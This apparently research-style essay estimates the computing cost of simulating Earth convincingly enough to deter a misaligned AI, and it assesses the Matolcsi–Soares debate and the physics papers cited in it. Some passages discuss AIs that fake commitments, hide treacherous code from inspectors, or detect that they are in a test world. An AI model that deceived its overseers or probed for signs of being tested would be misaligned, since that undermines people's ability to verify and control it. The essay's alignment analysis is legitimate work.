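With ordinary computing, a simulator that had the energy of a star could out-compute an AI limited to the energy available on Earth. The Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. If the AI used all of that light for computing, and the simulator's computers were no more efficient than the AI's, one star like the Sun could power two billion such AIs. It could power two million if imitating an AI took 1,000 times the energy the AI itself used. The AI could add nuclear power, but enough to make much difference would produce so much waste heat that the planet would become uninhabitable, and the AI would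 lose its reward because it had harmed people.

Quantum computers are a better objection to his view. An exact description of the state of 300 quantum bits can require 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of protons in the observable universe. A machine with 300 reliable quantum bits would easily fit on Earth. Nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to imitate every such machine, although nobody has proved that there isn't one. The simulator could run the AI's quantum programs on quantum computers of its own. This might still take only modest computing resources, but an estimate that counts only ordinary operations would leave them out.

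The simulator can also delay work. If the AI starts a calculation that will run for a year, the simulator need not do any of it until the AI is about to read the result. By then the simulator may have recognized the calculation as a test, in which case it stops the run without doing the work. Delay won't help when the AI uses partial results, as it would in most of its research and planning.

The AI also cannot multiply the computation the simulator needs by running simulations of its own. A world inside the AI's computers is another program, and the simulator only has to reproduce the operations those computers perform, whatever the program is. Suppose that an AI with 10^22 operations per second simulates 8 billion people, each at 10^15 operations per second. It needs 800 seconds to simulate one second of their lives, and for each of those 800 seconds the outer simulator still supplies only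 10^22 operations, plus its usual overhead. If the people in the inner world built a computer and simulated a third world, that one would run more slowly still. The infinite chains of simulations in Wolpert's framework do not contradict this, because his definition ignores how long a simulation takes.

Even an AI that used an enormous amount of computation couldn't be sure it had exceeded the simulator's limit. It would have to know how much computing power exists outside its world, and its surroundings may not be good evidence of that. Matolcsi suggests running some simulations in which the reachable universe is vastly smaller than ours. An AI in base reality would then have to consider that its world might be a simulation run from a much larger one.

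### Intelligence and the cost of checking

The simulator can run a mind without understanding it, just as programmers can run a chess program that beats all of them. It could run a young AI without knowing what any part of the AI's code was for. Judging the AI is harder, because the simulation ends long before anyone could see whether the AI keeps its word.

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (2022) imagines people today who have a paperclip-making AI locked in a box and offer to release it in exchange for part of the universe. The bargain works only if their decision depends on whether the AI would keep its promise. If they understand most of its mind but not all, a treacherous AI can hide what matters in the rest, such as a part that will later overwrite the commitment. A dishonest AI has an even stronger incentive to look honest than an honest AI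 has to make itself easy to read. Soares concludes that anyone who could check such a bargain could probably use the same knowledge to build an aligned AI, and wouldn't need the bargain.

For people today, that is a strong argument against relying on such a deal. The simulator, however, already has an aligned superintelligence. It can also copy the simulated AI, rerun it and read all of its memory, so the AI is much less able to hide anything. Having to understand the AI deeply mainly means the simulator needs more resources.

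Some limits apply however intelligent the inspectors are. Rice's theorem, which *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) summarizes, shows that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Inspectors may still be able to verify a particular program, especially if its author designed it for inspection. The simulator could make such a design a condition of the reward and treat any commitment it can't verify as a failure.

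The same paper uses Kleene's recursion theorem to argue that when an inspection rule is fully public, a program with access to the rule and to its own text can satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose. Matolcsi wants AIs to know in advance what conduct will earn the reward. The simulator can publish that standard, but it should keep its exact inspection method secret.

The inspectors do not have to be infallible. Take Matolcsi's example of one planet against ten, with p again the probability that the AI assigns to being in a simulation, and let q be the probability that inspectors would catch a false commitment. If the AI only pretends to bind itself, it keeps the extra planet in base reality, and in a simulation it still collects the ten planets whenever the inspectors miss the deception. Binding itself sincerely is the better choice when

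10pq > 1 − p

If p is one half, the inspectors need to catch more than a tenth of false commitments. If p is one sixth, they need to catch more than half. As p falls toward 1/11, they need to catch nearly all of them.

Matolcsi doesn't estimate how much computation the inspection would take. One crude method is to copy the AI at the cut-off point and observe the copies in many invented situations. A million copies, each running for a year at 10^22 operations per second, would use about 3 × 10^35 operations, which would take the planet-mass computer about a third of a millionth of a second. This figure excludes the computation needed to simulate the copies' surroundings. Such tests could not prove that the commitment will last, because the AI might recognize them, or might break the commitment only in a situation that wasn't tested.

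The inspectors would therefore have to analyse the AI's code as well. The necessary theory of minds might take a great deal of work to develop, but the simulator has to develop it only once, and may have done much of that work already to align its own AI. However, it must apply the theory in every run. This probably takes more resources for larger and more complex minds, which gives the simulator another reason to set an early cut-off point.

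## The case that a convincing physical world costs too much

In the low estimates so far, simulating the physical world adds little computation to simulating the minds in it. The strongest arguments for higher estimates start from physics. Every physical system holds information, and processing information takes time and energy, so physicists can calculate what it would take to copy part of the world in full. The requirements are enormous, but most of these calculations concern a much larger or more detailed world than a simulated history of a takeover needs.

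### Copying the whole universe

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated how much computing the universe could have done since the big bang. A quantum system needs a minimum time to change from one distinct state to another, and that time is shorter when the system has more energy. A system with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is a constant of about 10^-34 joule-seconds. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter close enough for its light to have reached us, over the roughly 10 billion years since the big bang, and got about 10^120 operations. He put the universe's memory at about 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if gravity can also store information.

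No computer built from all that matter could have done more. The same figures are the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately, so a complete copy would take the computing resources of a second universe.

A simulated takeover needs to cover only one planet for a few years. By Lloyd's rule, the Earth can perform at most 3.3 × 10^75 operations per second, or about 10^83 in a year. Bostrom's planet-mass computer would take more than 10^33 years to perform that many. But a simulated Earth would need far fewer operations than this limit, because nearly all of the Earth's energy is the mass energy of its atoms, which plays no part in ordinary events.

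### Vazza's three cases

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza has made the most detailed attempt to estimate the resources needed to simulate Earth. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), he asked whether a computer in a universe like ours could simulate all or part of our universe.

He first used the Bekenstein bound, a result from the physics of black holes, to limit how much information a region can hold. Under this bound, a sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. He then used Landauer's principle to find the energy needed to record that information, assuming the computer runs at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the big bang.

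| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Information | Energy to record it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10^-35 m | 3.5 × 10^124 bits | 8.9 × 10^101 J |
| The Earth in full detail | 1.6 × 10^-35 m | 9.8 × 10^74 bits | 2.6 × 10^52 J |
| The Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10^-23 m | 1.65 × 10^51 bits | 4.3 × 10^28 J |

Recording the visible universe in full would take about 3 × 10^30 times the energy it contains, which is about 2.7 × 10^71 joules if all its mass is counted as energy. Recording the Earth in full would take all the mass of about 140,000 Suns, converted to energy. Vazza compares this with the mass of a globular cluster (a dense ball of old stars) and with the energy needed to pull the Milky Way apart. He adds that the computer would need roughly the same amount again at every time step.

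Vazza's low-resolution Earth responds to people who think a simulator could leave out the finest detail. He looked for the coarsest grid that would still agree with experiments. Particle accelerators probe distances of about 10^-18 metres only inside their tunnels, and cosmic rays probe much smaller distances only in the atmosphere. But neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, pass through the whole planet, and IceCube, an observatory at the South Pole, has detected some with energies of about 10^17 electronvolts. Such a neutrino has a wavelength of 1.2 × 10^-23 metres, so he used that as the grid size.

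Recording this coarser Earth once would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, and Vazza accepts that a fairly advanced civilization might have that much. Running it is the difficulty. Light crosses one cell of the grid in 4.1 × 10^-32 seconds, so the computer would have to update every cell more than 10^31 times for each simulated second. Vazza gave the job to the most powerful computer he could imagine, a black hole about a nanometre in radius with the mass of an asteroid. It would need between 1.3 million and 95 million years per simulated second, depending on its temperature. (His text gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but the 4.2 × 10^13 seconds he calculated is 1.3 million.)

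A simulated AI would not notice the delay, but at the faster of those speeds one simulated year would take about 40 trillion years. Vazza calculates that the computer would need between 10^66 and 10^68 watts to run the simulation as fast as real life. At that rate it would use up all the energy in the visible universe in 48 minutes to three days.

He also tried a longer time step of 10^-20 seconds, close to the shortest interval measured in a laboratory. A simulated second then takes minutes or hours to compute. He puts the power needed at 10^37 to 10^40 watts, similar to the output of the brightest quasars. This looks like a mistake that makes the simulation seem more feasible, because scaling his earlier figures down in proportion to the number of steps gives about 10^54 to 10^56 watts.

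### An Earth made of atoms

Vazza's two cases about the Earth are the right size for a takeover history, but his method greatly overestimates the information they need. It uses the Bekenstein bound, the most information that could fit inside a sphere with the Earth's size and energy, which is far more than the Earth contains. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms, and the entropy of hot rock and metal (a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are possible) is roughly ten bits per atom. That makes about 10^51 bits, which is 10^24 times less than the bound. A complete record of the Earth's atoms would therefore save 24 factors of ten, although Vazza thinks it implausible that a world could need several factors of ten less information than he assumes.

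Vazza also overestimates the energy needed for each step. Landauer's principle applies only to erasure, and a computer doesn't have to erase its whole memory every time it updates the world. Lloyd points out that a computer needs energy to flip a bit but doesn't have to lose that energy as heat. Vazza knows this and replies that some erasure is unavoidable, both in ordinary logic and in correcting errors. He is right, but that doesn't justify assuming that every bit is erased at every step.

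Simulating neutrinos does not require such a fine grid either. Physicists who study IceCube's data already simulate neutrinos crossing the Earth on ordinary computers. Their programs calculate the probability that a neutrino will hit something along its path, without dividing the planet into cells. Vazza's cells are about one ten-trillionth the width of an atom, and he himself says they are smaller than anything known to matter in biology.

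A fairer price for a detailed Earth comes from counting its atoms. Simulations of molecules commonly use steps of about 10^-15 seconds. If the computer spends just one operation on each atom at each step, a year takes

10^50 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^72 operations

This is far less than Vazza's method requires, but it still strongly supports the pessimists. It is about 10^40 times the middle estimate for simulating everyone's minds, and would take the planet-mass computer 10^23 years. If each operation erased one bit at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the run would use up the entire mass of about 450 Suns, converted to energy. Matolcsi's view that the payments would take most of the resources would then be wrong, because ten planets are tiny compared with 450 Suns. Using a real planet would take fewer resources than simulating one in this much detail.

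### The extra cost of quantum matter

Counting one operation per atom assumes that a computer can follow atoms one at a time, which isn't always possible in quantum mechanics. An electron's spin, for example, can point up or down. Two electrons have four combinations of spins (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), and each added electron doubles the number of combinations. A full quantum description gives each combination a number called an amplitude. Amplitudes can reinforce or cancel one another, so in general the computer has to track them all.

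For 50 particles the list has 2^50 entries, or about 1.1 × 10^15. At 16 bytes each, they fill 18,000 terabytes, nearly twice what Izhikevich would have needed to store every synapse in a brain. For 300 particles the list has about 2 × 10^90 entries, twice the number of bits that Lloyd estimates all the matter in the universe could hold. Better hardware would add few particles, since even a memory with the mass of the Earth, storing one bit in every hundred carbon atoms, could hold the amplitudes of only about 154.

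A quantum computer avoids the doubling because its own parts also have amplitudes. It can represent 300 two-state particles with 300 reliable quantum bits, plus whatever it needs to correct errors, and its workload grows roughly in proportion to the size of the system it simulates. Simulating a large piece of matter would still take a lot of computing resources. A quantum computer that tracked the whole Earth would need at least one quantum bit for each two-state particle, and Vazza argues that no quantum computer could exceed the limits he uses, since they apply to any physical device.

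Ordinary computers can also avoid writing out the whole list. One of the most important methods is quantum Monte Carlo, which gives each possible configuration of a system a weight and then samples configurations at random in proportion to their weights. This works well if every weight is zero or positive, as a probability must be. But in many systems some weights are negative or complex, and the contributions nearly cancel. The number of samples needed can then grow exponentially with the size of the system, a difficulty physicists call the sign problem.

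Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017), in *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem*, showed that for some kinds of matter no local change of description can cure the sign problem. Their main example is a version of the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which particles confined to a thin layer in a strong magnetic field behave collectively. Excitations travel around the edge of the layer in one direction only. If a local change of description could make all the weights positive, every excitation would need a partner traveling the opposite way along the same edge. No such partner exists, so no local change can make all the weights positive.

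The result covers one family of methods applied to certain systems of bosons (one of the two basic classes of particle). Ringel and Kovrizhin set aside methods that use non-local changes of description, and they call the search for an obstacle to classical simulation in general "a rather ill-defined task". They do not claim to prove that we don't live in a simulation, though some press coverage in 2017 took their result that way. *Geometric and computational aspects of chiral topological quantum matter* (Golan, 2021) extended the result to a broad class of related phases of matter and to one of the methods the earlier paper left out. Many other phases are free of the sign problem, and ordinary computers can simulate them efficiently.

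Simulating an Earth-sized world runs into the exponential computing requirement only in particular places. The simulator can model streets and weather without tracking the amplitudes of 300 particles together, but it might have to do so for a laboratory in which a young AI tests new materials. It would then probably need quantum hardware, as it would to simulate the AI's quantum computers.

### The argument from undecidability

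Some physicists go further and argue that no amount of hardware would be enough. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a simulated universe is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

Faizal and colleagues start from the hope that physicists will one day derive space, time and everything in them from a finite list of axioms. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any such system leaves some true statements unprovable if it is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic. They believe that some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They also cite proofs that no algorithm can answer certain general questions about matter, such as whether a material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. They infer that reality rests on what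 they call "non-algorithmic understanding". A simulation runs an algorithm, so in their view it would always leave that understanding out.

The weak step is the inference from limits on what a theory can prove to limits on what a computer can run. A computer can carry out every step of a program even though no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Similarly, it could compute what a simulated world does next without being able to prove every truth about that world. The result about energy gaps applies to idealized, infinitely large materials, and a computer can in principle find the gap in any finite sample.

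*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) makes this objection in a direct comment on the paper. To show that an algorithm can't simulate the universe, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process that solves a problem no Turing machine can solve, and nobody has found one. Until someone does, undecidable statements show a limit on what we can know but are not evidence about what the universe can compute. Smith and Stocks (2026), in *The Meta-Theory of Everything*, accept that the microscopic states of black holes may be undecidable but see no need for a new form of understanding to reach them. Some questions may have no answer within the theory. *Timeless Projection and Counterspace* (2025), a preprint that relies on its author's own unusual framework, makes a more useful distinction between computing every truth about the deepest level of reality and approximating what people can observe.

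Khan (2025), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, is more favourable and asks only for a clearer account of non-algorithmic understanding. However, Khan co-wrote two of the works that the original paper cites, and so is not an independent judge. The original team's *Reply to “Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything”* explains that the claim is about reality itself, not human thought. This clarifies the claim but doesn't supply the missing physical process.

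Even a sound version of the argument would barely weaken simulation-based deterrence. It would rule out a perfect copy of the universe, but a simulated takeover only has to produce believable observations for a few years. And if nature contained a process that no algorithm could imitate, a simulator in the same universe could use that process in its own machines.

### Whose physics, and how much detail

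Vazza's and Lloyd's figures apply only if the simulator's universe has physics like ours. Vazza tested how much this matters by generating a million imaginary universes in which six physical constants varied at random across 20 orders of magnitude. He looked for universes that could run his low-resolution simulation of Earth in real time on the equivalent of one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Many combinations of constants allowed this, but all describe universes very unlike ours.

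The deterrence proposal should assume that the simulators' physics is like ours, since they would be a civilization descended from us. The AI can't be sure of this, however. Even if it proved that our universe lacks the resources to simulate Earth, it might still be in a simulation run from a universe with different laws. But it would have less reason to think that the simulators were the humans who had offered it a reward.

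The figures for the Earth also assume the simulator must compute fine detail everywhere, even where no one checks it. In the conclusion of *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza exempts a simulation of a single person's brain, with everything else a hallucination. He thinks this exemption doesn't cover a world shared by many people, because their experiences have to agree, and once some of them do physics experiments, the simulator needs a consistent model of the planet down to very small scales.

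Edge and Brown (2026) reject that step in *Commentary: Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, published in the same journal as Vazza's paper. In their summary of the response, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they object that Vazza doesn't address Bostrom's basic premise. Bostrom's simulator adds microscopic detail only on demand. Vazza (2026) replied on social media that he stood by his result.

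The critics are right that the simulator only has to produce the right readings for experiments, and that an instrument samples very little of the world. The IceCube neutrino detector monitors about one cubic kilometre of ice, roughly a trillionth of the Earth's volume. The simulator could give it believable neutrinos without computing the rest of the planet in the same detail.

But the simulator has to leave out nearly everything. If the planet-mass computer used one operation per atom every 10^-15 seconds, it could simulate 10^27 atoms in real time. That is about ten kilograms of water, less than an adult human body contains.

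## Partial, coarse-grained and physical substitutes for a full simulation

A simulator that can't compute every atom can add fine detail only where someone looks, model only large-scale behaviour, start the run late, simulate a smaller world or use a real planet. Most of these methods can be combined. They save enormous amounts of computation but can make the simulated world inconsistent in places.

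### Detail on demand

With on-demand detail, the simulator works out fine structure only when someone looks. Suppose the AI puts a cube of silicon 100 nanometres across under an electron microscope. The cube contains about 5 × 10^7 atoms. At one operation per atom every 10^-15 seconds, following them for a second takes 5 × 10^22 operations. If the AI ran a million such microscopes without a break for a year, the simulator would need

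10^6 × 5 × 10^22 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.6 × 10^36 operations

This is more than 6,000 times the middle estimate for everyone's minds, but the planet-mass computer could do it in under two millionths of a second. Following every atom on Earth for the same year would take about 2 × 10^36 times as many operations.

The simulator has to store whatever anyone has seen, in case someone looks again, but this takes little memory. At 100 bits per atom, storing a billion of these cubes would take less than a hundred-millionth of the memory needed for the synapses of 8 billion people.

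The harder problem is that fine structure has effects before anyone looks at it. Suppose the simulator decides from a rough description that a steel bar snaps on Monday, and the AI examines the broken surface on Tuesday. The simulator then has to invent a flaw that would have broken the bar at that load and that fits the steel mill's records and the other bars from the same batch. Finding such a flaw can take many attempts. The simulator can pause the run while it searches, or it can go back to Monday, compute the bar in full detail and redo everything since.

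A 2002 New Scientist article on the simulation argument suggested that minds inside a simulation might accept oddities at the atomic scale as "just the way things are". An AI that has never known another world might accept them, but that does little for deterrence. If every simulated world had simpler physics than ours, an AI in base reality that knew about the simplification could check for it and conclude that its own world was real.

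### Coarse-graining

The air in an office shows why coarse-graining works. *Prediction* (2010) explains that the path of each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but that most questions about the air need only approximate answers. So a simulator can divide the air into cells and track the average pressure, temperature and wind in each.

Take the lowest ten kilometres of the Earth's atmosphere, divided into cells one metre across. There are about 5 × 10^18 of them. If each takes 1,000 operations every thousandth of a second, a year takes

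5 × 10^18 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.6 × 10^32 operations

That is slightly less than the middle estimate for simulating the people. Making the cells a tenth as wide multiplies their number by 1,000 and requires time steps a tenth as long, so the amount of computation rises 10,000-fold. For each simulated year, the planet-mass computer would need just under three minutes with millimetre cells and 5 million years with micrometre cells.

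A simulation that averages the air won't produce the same weather as one that tracks individual molecules. This doesn't matter, because the simulator needs a plausible history rather than a correct prediction of a real one, and nobody in the simulation can compare the two versions.

Irreducibility is the idea that some processes have no shortcut. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether it rules out coarse-graining for complicated systems. They used the 256 simplest rules of the kind that includes Rule 30, in which each cell in a row is black or white. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value and looked for a new rule that governed the blocks. According to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), grouping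 the starting pattern and then applying the new rule had to give the same result as running the original rule and then grouping the outcome.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if its cells are grouped in blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, every three steps of Rule 146 correspond to one step of a much simpler rule, Rule 128. Under Rule 128, a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so it is black after t steps of Rule 128 only if it and the t blocks on either side all started black. A block's state a million steps ahead can therefore be worked out directly from the starting pattern, but Rule 128 gives no information about structures smaller than a block.

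Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, including Rule 30, and didn't know whether this was because they lacked computing power or for some deeper reason. Their proof that an irreducible system can become predictable rests on Rule 110, which can carry out any computation. The predictable version they found is trivial, because every cell turns white after one step. Other coarse versions of Rule 110 kept more of its behaviour but saved less. With blocks of 11 cells, they could drop only 463 of the 2,048 possible block patterns. Rule 146 is a more useful example, but nobody had proved that it is irreducible.

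The result shows that irreducible fine detail doesn't always prevent prediction at a larger scale, but it doesn't guarantee a useful coarse version of any particular physical process. Whether a detail is redundant depends on what the coarse description has to capture. The simulator chooses this in advance, so the main risk is that the AI then measures something else. For a data centre, the simulator might use a coarse model of the walls and the cooling water, but it would still have to run the AI's programs step by step.

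### A late start with a fabricated past

The simulator could start a run only a year before the takeover, with full libraries and adults who already have memories. Simulating today's population for a year takes about 1/600 as much computation as simulating every human mind in history. A late start also avoids simulating some four billion years of geology and evolution.

In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares used a box of gas to explain why inventing a past is difficult. Suppose someone compressed the gas into a corner long ago and then let it spread. A simulator could easily invent positions for the molecules that look right today, but almost none of them would lead to the corner if traced backwards. With just 30 molecules and a corner that takes up a tenth of the box, only about one arrangement in 10^30 would do so. Starting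 the simulation ten minutes earlier hardly helps. Soares argued that to match real histories as closely as physics does, the simulator would have to begin more or less at the big bang.

Matolcsi replied that the AI can't tell a real past from a plausible one either. Soares later withdrew the objection and accepted that the AI should take the deal if the simulations are compelling and it can't tell whether it is in one.

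The AI can still check records against each other, and a million records make about 5 × 10^11 pairs. For example, tree rings must agree with radiocarbon dates, and genomes with family registers. The safest way to make the records agree is to derive them all from one computed history, but computing that history uses up part of the compute saved.

A simulator descended from humanity could copy much of the past instead. Earth's real archives, museum specimens and rocks are consistent because the same events produced them. However, a copied past works only for societies very like ours, and the simulator would still have to reconstruct the memories of everyone alive when the simulation starts.

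The AI's training isn't worth faking. Even if training used all the AI chips that existed in January 2026 for a year, it would take only about a five-hundredth of the computation needed to simulate the people. Real training also produces an AI whose knowledge and habits match its training data.

### Simulating only the laboratory

In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson described how small a simulation might be. In his example, someone from the future wants to attend a party at the turn of the millennium. The simulation lasts one night and contains the people in the building, plus perhaps a few visible from it. If the guest leaves to wander the city, the simulator might erase the partygoers and create people for the streets. Hanson compared this with simulations of a vibrating aircraft wing, which engineers usually make more detailed where the wing bends most.

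For a young AI, the equivalent of the party is the laboratory that built it. Simulating 1,000 people for a year takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at the middle estimate, one eight-millionth of the figure for 8 billion people. The total falls much less because the simulator still has to run the AI, which uses about 3 × 10^29 operations in the year at 10^22 operations per second. Simulating only the laboratory therefore reduces the computation for all the minds, human and AI, by a factor of about 800.

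A simulation of a party can leave out the rest of the world, but an AI attempting a takeover has to deal with banks, armies and power stations, so the simulator must either enlarge the simulated world or stop. In an email reply to Hanson, Bostrom (2001) thought that simulators would often end their simulations once they required a lot of computation, which he expected to happen when the civilization inside became posthuman. To be useful here, the simulation must run at least until the AI has decided whether to spare anyone. The simulator could still use small simulations for screening, by running many AIs in simulated laboratories and building a larger world only for those that begin a takeover.

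Another way to keep the world small is to limit what anyone in it can discover. In a comment on Noosphere89's post *Logical Decision Theories* (2022), jacob_cannell proposed testing AI designs in worlds where nobody can build or discover computers. An AI raised there would lack the concepts it needs to suspect it was in a simulation. Such worlds might suit safety testing, but a simulated history of an AI takeover has to include computers and AI research, and preferably the deterrence proposal itself.

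### Simpler people and actors

A simulation that has to cover the whole world can still model some people in less detail. Hanson suggested that people far from the action might behave according to statistics from earlier simulations, or replay "cached" records of previously simulated people. Some members of a crowd might be very simple programs, like film extras who only mumble.

Suppose that at any moment only one person in a thousand has to be simulated at 10^15 FLOP per second, and a simpler model can simulate everyone else at 10^12 each. The two groups then use about the same amount of computation, and the total for 8 billion people is 500 times lower than if everyone were simulated at 10^15.

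Using simple models of people saves less computation when many of them are examined closely at once. A human visitor can talk to only a few people at a time, but an AI that controls the world's telephones could interview millions and compare their answers. Whenever it talks to a simply modeled person, the simulator has to switch to a fuller model, with a childhood, friends and opinions that fit what others have already said. Cached people are even less flexible, because a recording contains no answers to questions that nobody asked in the earlier run.

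Actors from outside the simulation can answer new questions, but they don't save computation. Each actor is a complete mind, probably with more knowledge than the character requires, and playing 8 billion people for a year takes 8 billion years of acting unless one actor can play several people at once. The reason to use them is moral. Matolcsi notes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that not everyone believes a good afterlife can make up for every harm.

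Replacing the people could also change which reward the AI wants. If its goals concern the people in its world, it may lose interest in those goals when it learns that those people were actors or had no inner life. Matolcsi would then try to negotiate another morally acceptable reward that the AI valued as highly.

### Sharing one past among many runs

Different runs can also share computation. The simulator computes one past, saves its complete state and starts each run from a copy. To make the histories diverge, it can vary the random numbers used in training the AI or a decision by one of the AI's developers.

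Suppose 1,000 runs each need 50 years of background and one year of takeover. The number of simulated years is

without sharing: 1,000 × (50 + 1) = 51,000

with sharing: 50 + (1,000 × 1) = 1,050

At the middle estimate for simulating the people, sharing the history before the split reduces the total by 98 percent, from 1.3 × 10^37 FLOP to 2.6 × 10^35. Adding branches can't reduce the average below one simulated year per run, because everything after the split has to be computed separately.

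Sharing also weakens the case for fabricating the past. Simulating every human mind in history would be equivalent to simulating today's population for 600 years. If 1,000 one-year branches shared that background, it would add only 0.6 of a year to each. Its records of human affairs would also agree with one another, because the simulator would have computed the events behind them.

Saving the state of everyone's synapses takes a little over a tonne of memory. Running the branches one after another requires only the saved copy and one working copy, while running them all at once requires about a thousand tonnes.

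The main disadvantage is that any mistake in the shared past appears in all 1,000 branches, and the branches include only the AIs that this past could produce. Matolcsi would also like some runs in which human society is less coordinated and less prepared than ours. Those runs would have to split off much earlier, which reduces the saving.

### Chips, chemistry and instruments

These shortcuts work best when most of the world isn't examined closely. An AI that has taken over will want more computers, new materials and better instruments, and it will have to study matter closely to get them.

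A working chip is easy to simulate because its designers made each transistor behave as a switch despite the jitter of its atoms. The simulator can run the logic and ignore the material. It can no longer do so when the AI tries to improve the chip, because the AI then investigates leaking current, wear and errors that arise in structures a few dozen atoms wide.

Simulating every atom in the active layer of the 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in January 2026 gives a high estimate of the computation required. An H100 has an area of about eight square centimetres. If the active layer is 100 nanometres deep, it contains about 4 × 10^18 atoms per chip, or 6 × 10^25 across all the chips. At one operation per atom every 10^-15 seconds, simulating one year takes 1.9 × 10^48 operations, or 22 days on the planet-mass computer. That is about 4 × 10^18 times as many operations as the chips themselves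 perform. A civilization with many planets could do this, although the estimate leaves out the extra computation for quantum effects.

The planet-mass computer can follow only about ten kilograms of matter in real time, so the simulator could never follow a whole chemical industry atom by atom. Usually it doesn't need to, because a sample of a million molecules can show how fast a reaction runs. But a small sample would probably miss rare causes that can change the result, such as a single speck that determines when a solution crystallizes or a trace of sulphur that ruins a catalyst.

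Instruments make a partial simulation harder to keep consistent because several readings can depend on the same physical fact. An impurity in a crystal might change the crystal's colour, the light it absorbs and the failure rate of chips made from it. If the simulator invents these readings separately, they may imply different amounts of impurity. To keep them consistent, it has to choose one amount and calculate every reading from it, which means simulating the impurity. The more kinds of measurement the AI makes, the more of its world the simulator has to compute and the less computation the shortcuts save.

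### A smaller cosmos

Matolcsi's idea of giving some simulated Earths a vastly smaller reachable universe is also meant to help with bargaining. If the universe outside the simulation is much larger than the one inside, a tiny share of it would be worth more to the AI than anything it could conquer inside.

Simulating a smaller universe saves little computation if the run ends while the AI is still on Earth, since the simulator then only has to supply telescope readings. It would save more if the simulator let the AI launch probes, because they would have fewer places to visit. However, other evidence, such as the ages of stars and the radiation left over from the big bang, has to be consistent with the smaller universe.

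Simulating a small cosmos also deters a real AI less directly. An AI in base reality would see a large universe and know it wasn't in one of the small simulated ones. It would have to reason by analogy that if civilizations in large universes simulate smaller ones, its own universe may be a simulation run in a still larger one. In the comments, Matolcsi said he found this confusing. If there is a largest universe, nobody is simulating its inhabitants, so nobody would reward their generosity. He hopes civilizations make the commitment before they learn how large their universe is compared with others.

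### Real planets under an artificial sky

Matolcsi's fallback is to use real planets instead of computer simulations. Tiny robots would watch what happened, and fake stars would hide what the simulator was doing with the rest of the universe. A real planet already has the chemistry, quantum effects and consistent rocks that a computer would struggle to reproduce. Simulating every atom on such a planet for a year would take 3 × 10^72 operations. Matolcsi also sees planets as insurance in case counting simulations turns out to be invalid in an infinite universe, since he can't see why these planets would count for less than our Earth.

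Using physical planets instead of a simulation would take many planets and a long time. Life on Earth took roughly four billion years to produce computers, and a physical planet can't run faster, pause or return to a saved state. It also can't branch, so 1,000 histories need 1,000 planets. That is still only a tenth of the 10,000 planets the simulator would give away if every AI in those histories earned the full reward. Light is less of a constraint, since one star like the Sun could power lamps for up to two billion planets if no energy were wasted.

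The simulator could save time by stocking a planet with adult organisms or a ready-made society, but it would then have to fabricate fossils and archives again. It would also still need an artificial sky that produces believable neutrinos and gravitational waves as well as starlight, unless the robots tamper with the detectors. A spacecraft that travels far enough will reach the edge of this artificial sky.

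### Watching real alien societies

Soares accepted a variant that uses a real society with a genuine history instead of a computed world or a specially prepared planet. After a private discussion with Matolcsi about a possible bet, he wrote that the simulator could look for naturally evolved life within its territory and wait until one of these societies was about to launch a misaligned AI. The simulator would stay hidden, watch what the AI did and reward it for sparing its makers.

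Soares cautioned that there may be no such aliens nearby and that hiding from them may take substantial resources. A civilization that had spread through their region might have to leave nearby stars untouched or put up an artificial sky to conceal what it had done with them. The civilization also couldn't choose how many of these societies exist or when they build AI. Matolcsi estimated, for another purpose, that the nearest expansionist aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise they would already have conquered the Earth. Societies that haven't yet left their planet could be closer, but nobody knows how common they are.

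Soares also thought that hiding added nothing, because the simulator could approach the AI openly, buy its makers from it for one star and give them a second star to live on. An AI that expected such an offer would have a reason to save copies of its makers. But it could kill its makers and keep the copies, so such a sale gives much weaker protection than Matolcsi wants, and Soares warned that other aliens might buy the copies for strange purposes. Matolcsi would still run artificial histories, because an AI that eventually found no friendly aliens within reach would otherwise have nobody to bargain with.

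## Whether a young superintelligence could detect the simulation

Any shortcut in a simulated world might give the AI inside it a clue that the world is simulated. The proposal is meant to influence an AI in base reality, which has no such clues to find. But if most simulated worlds have flaws that an AI would notice, the AI in base reality can infer from the absence of flaws that its world is probably real.

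### The price of a flaw

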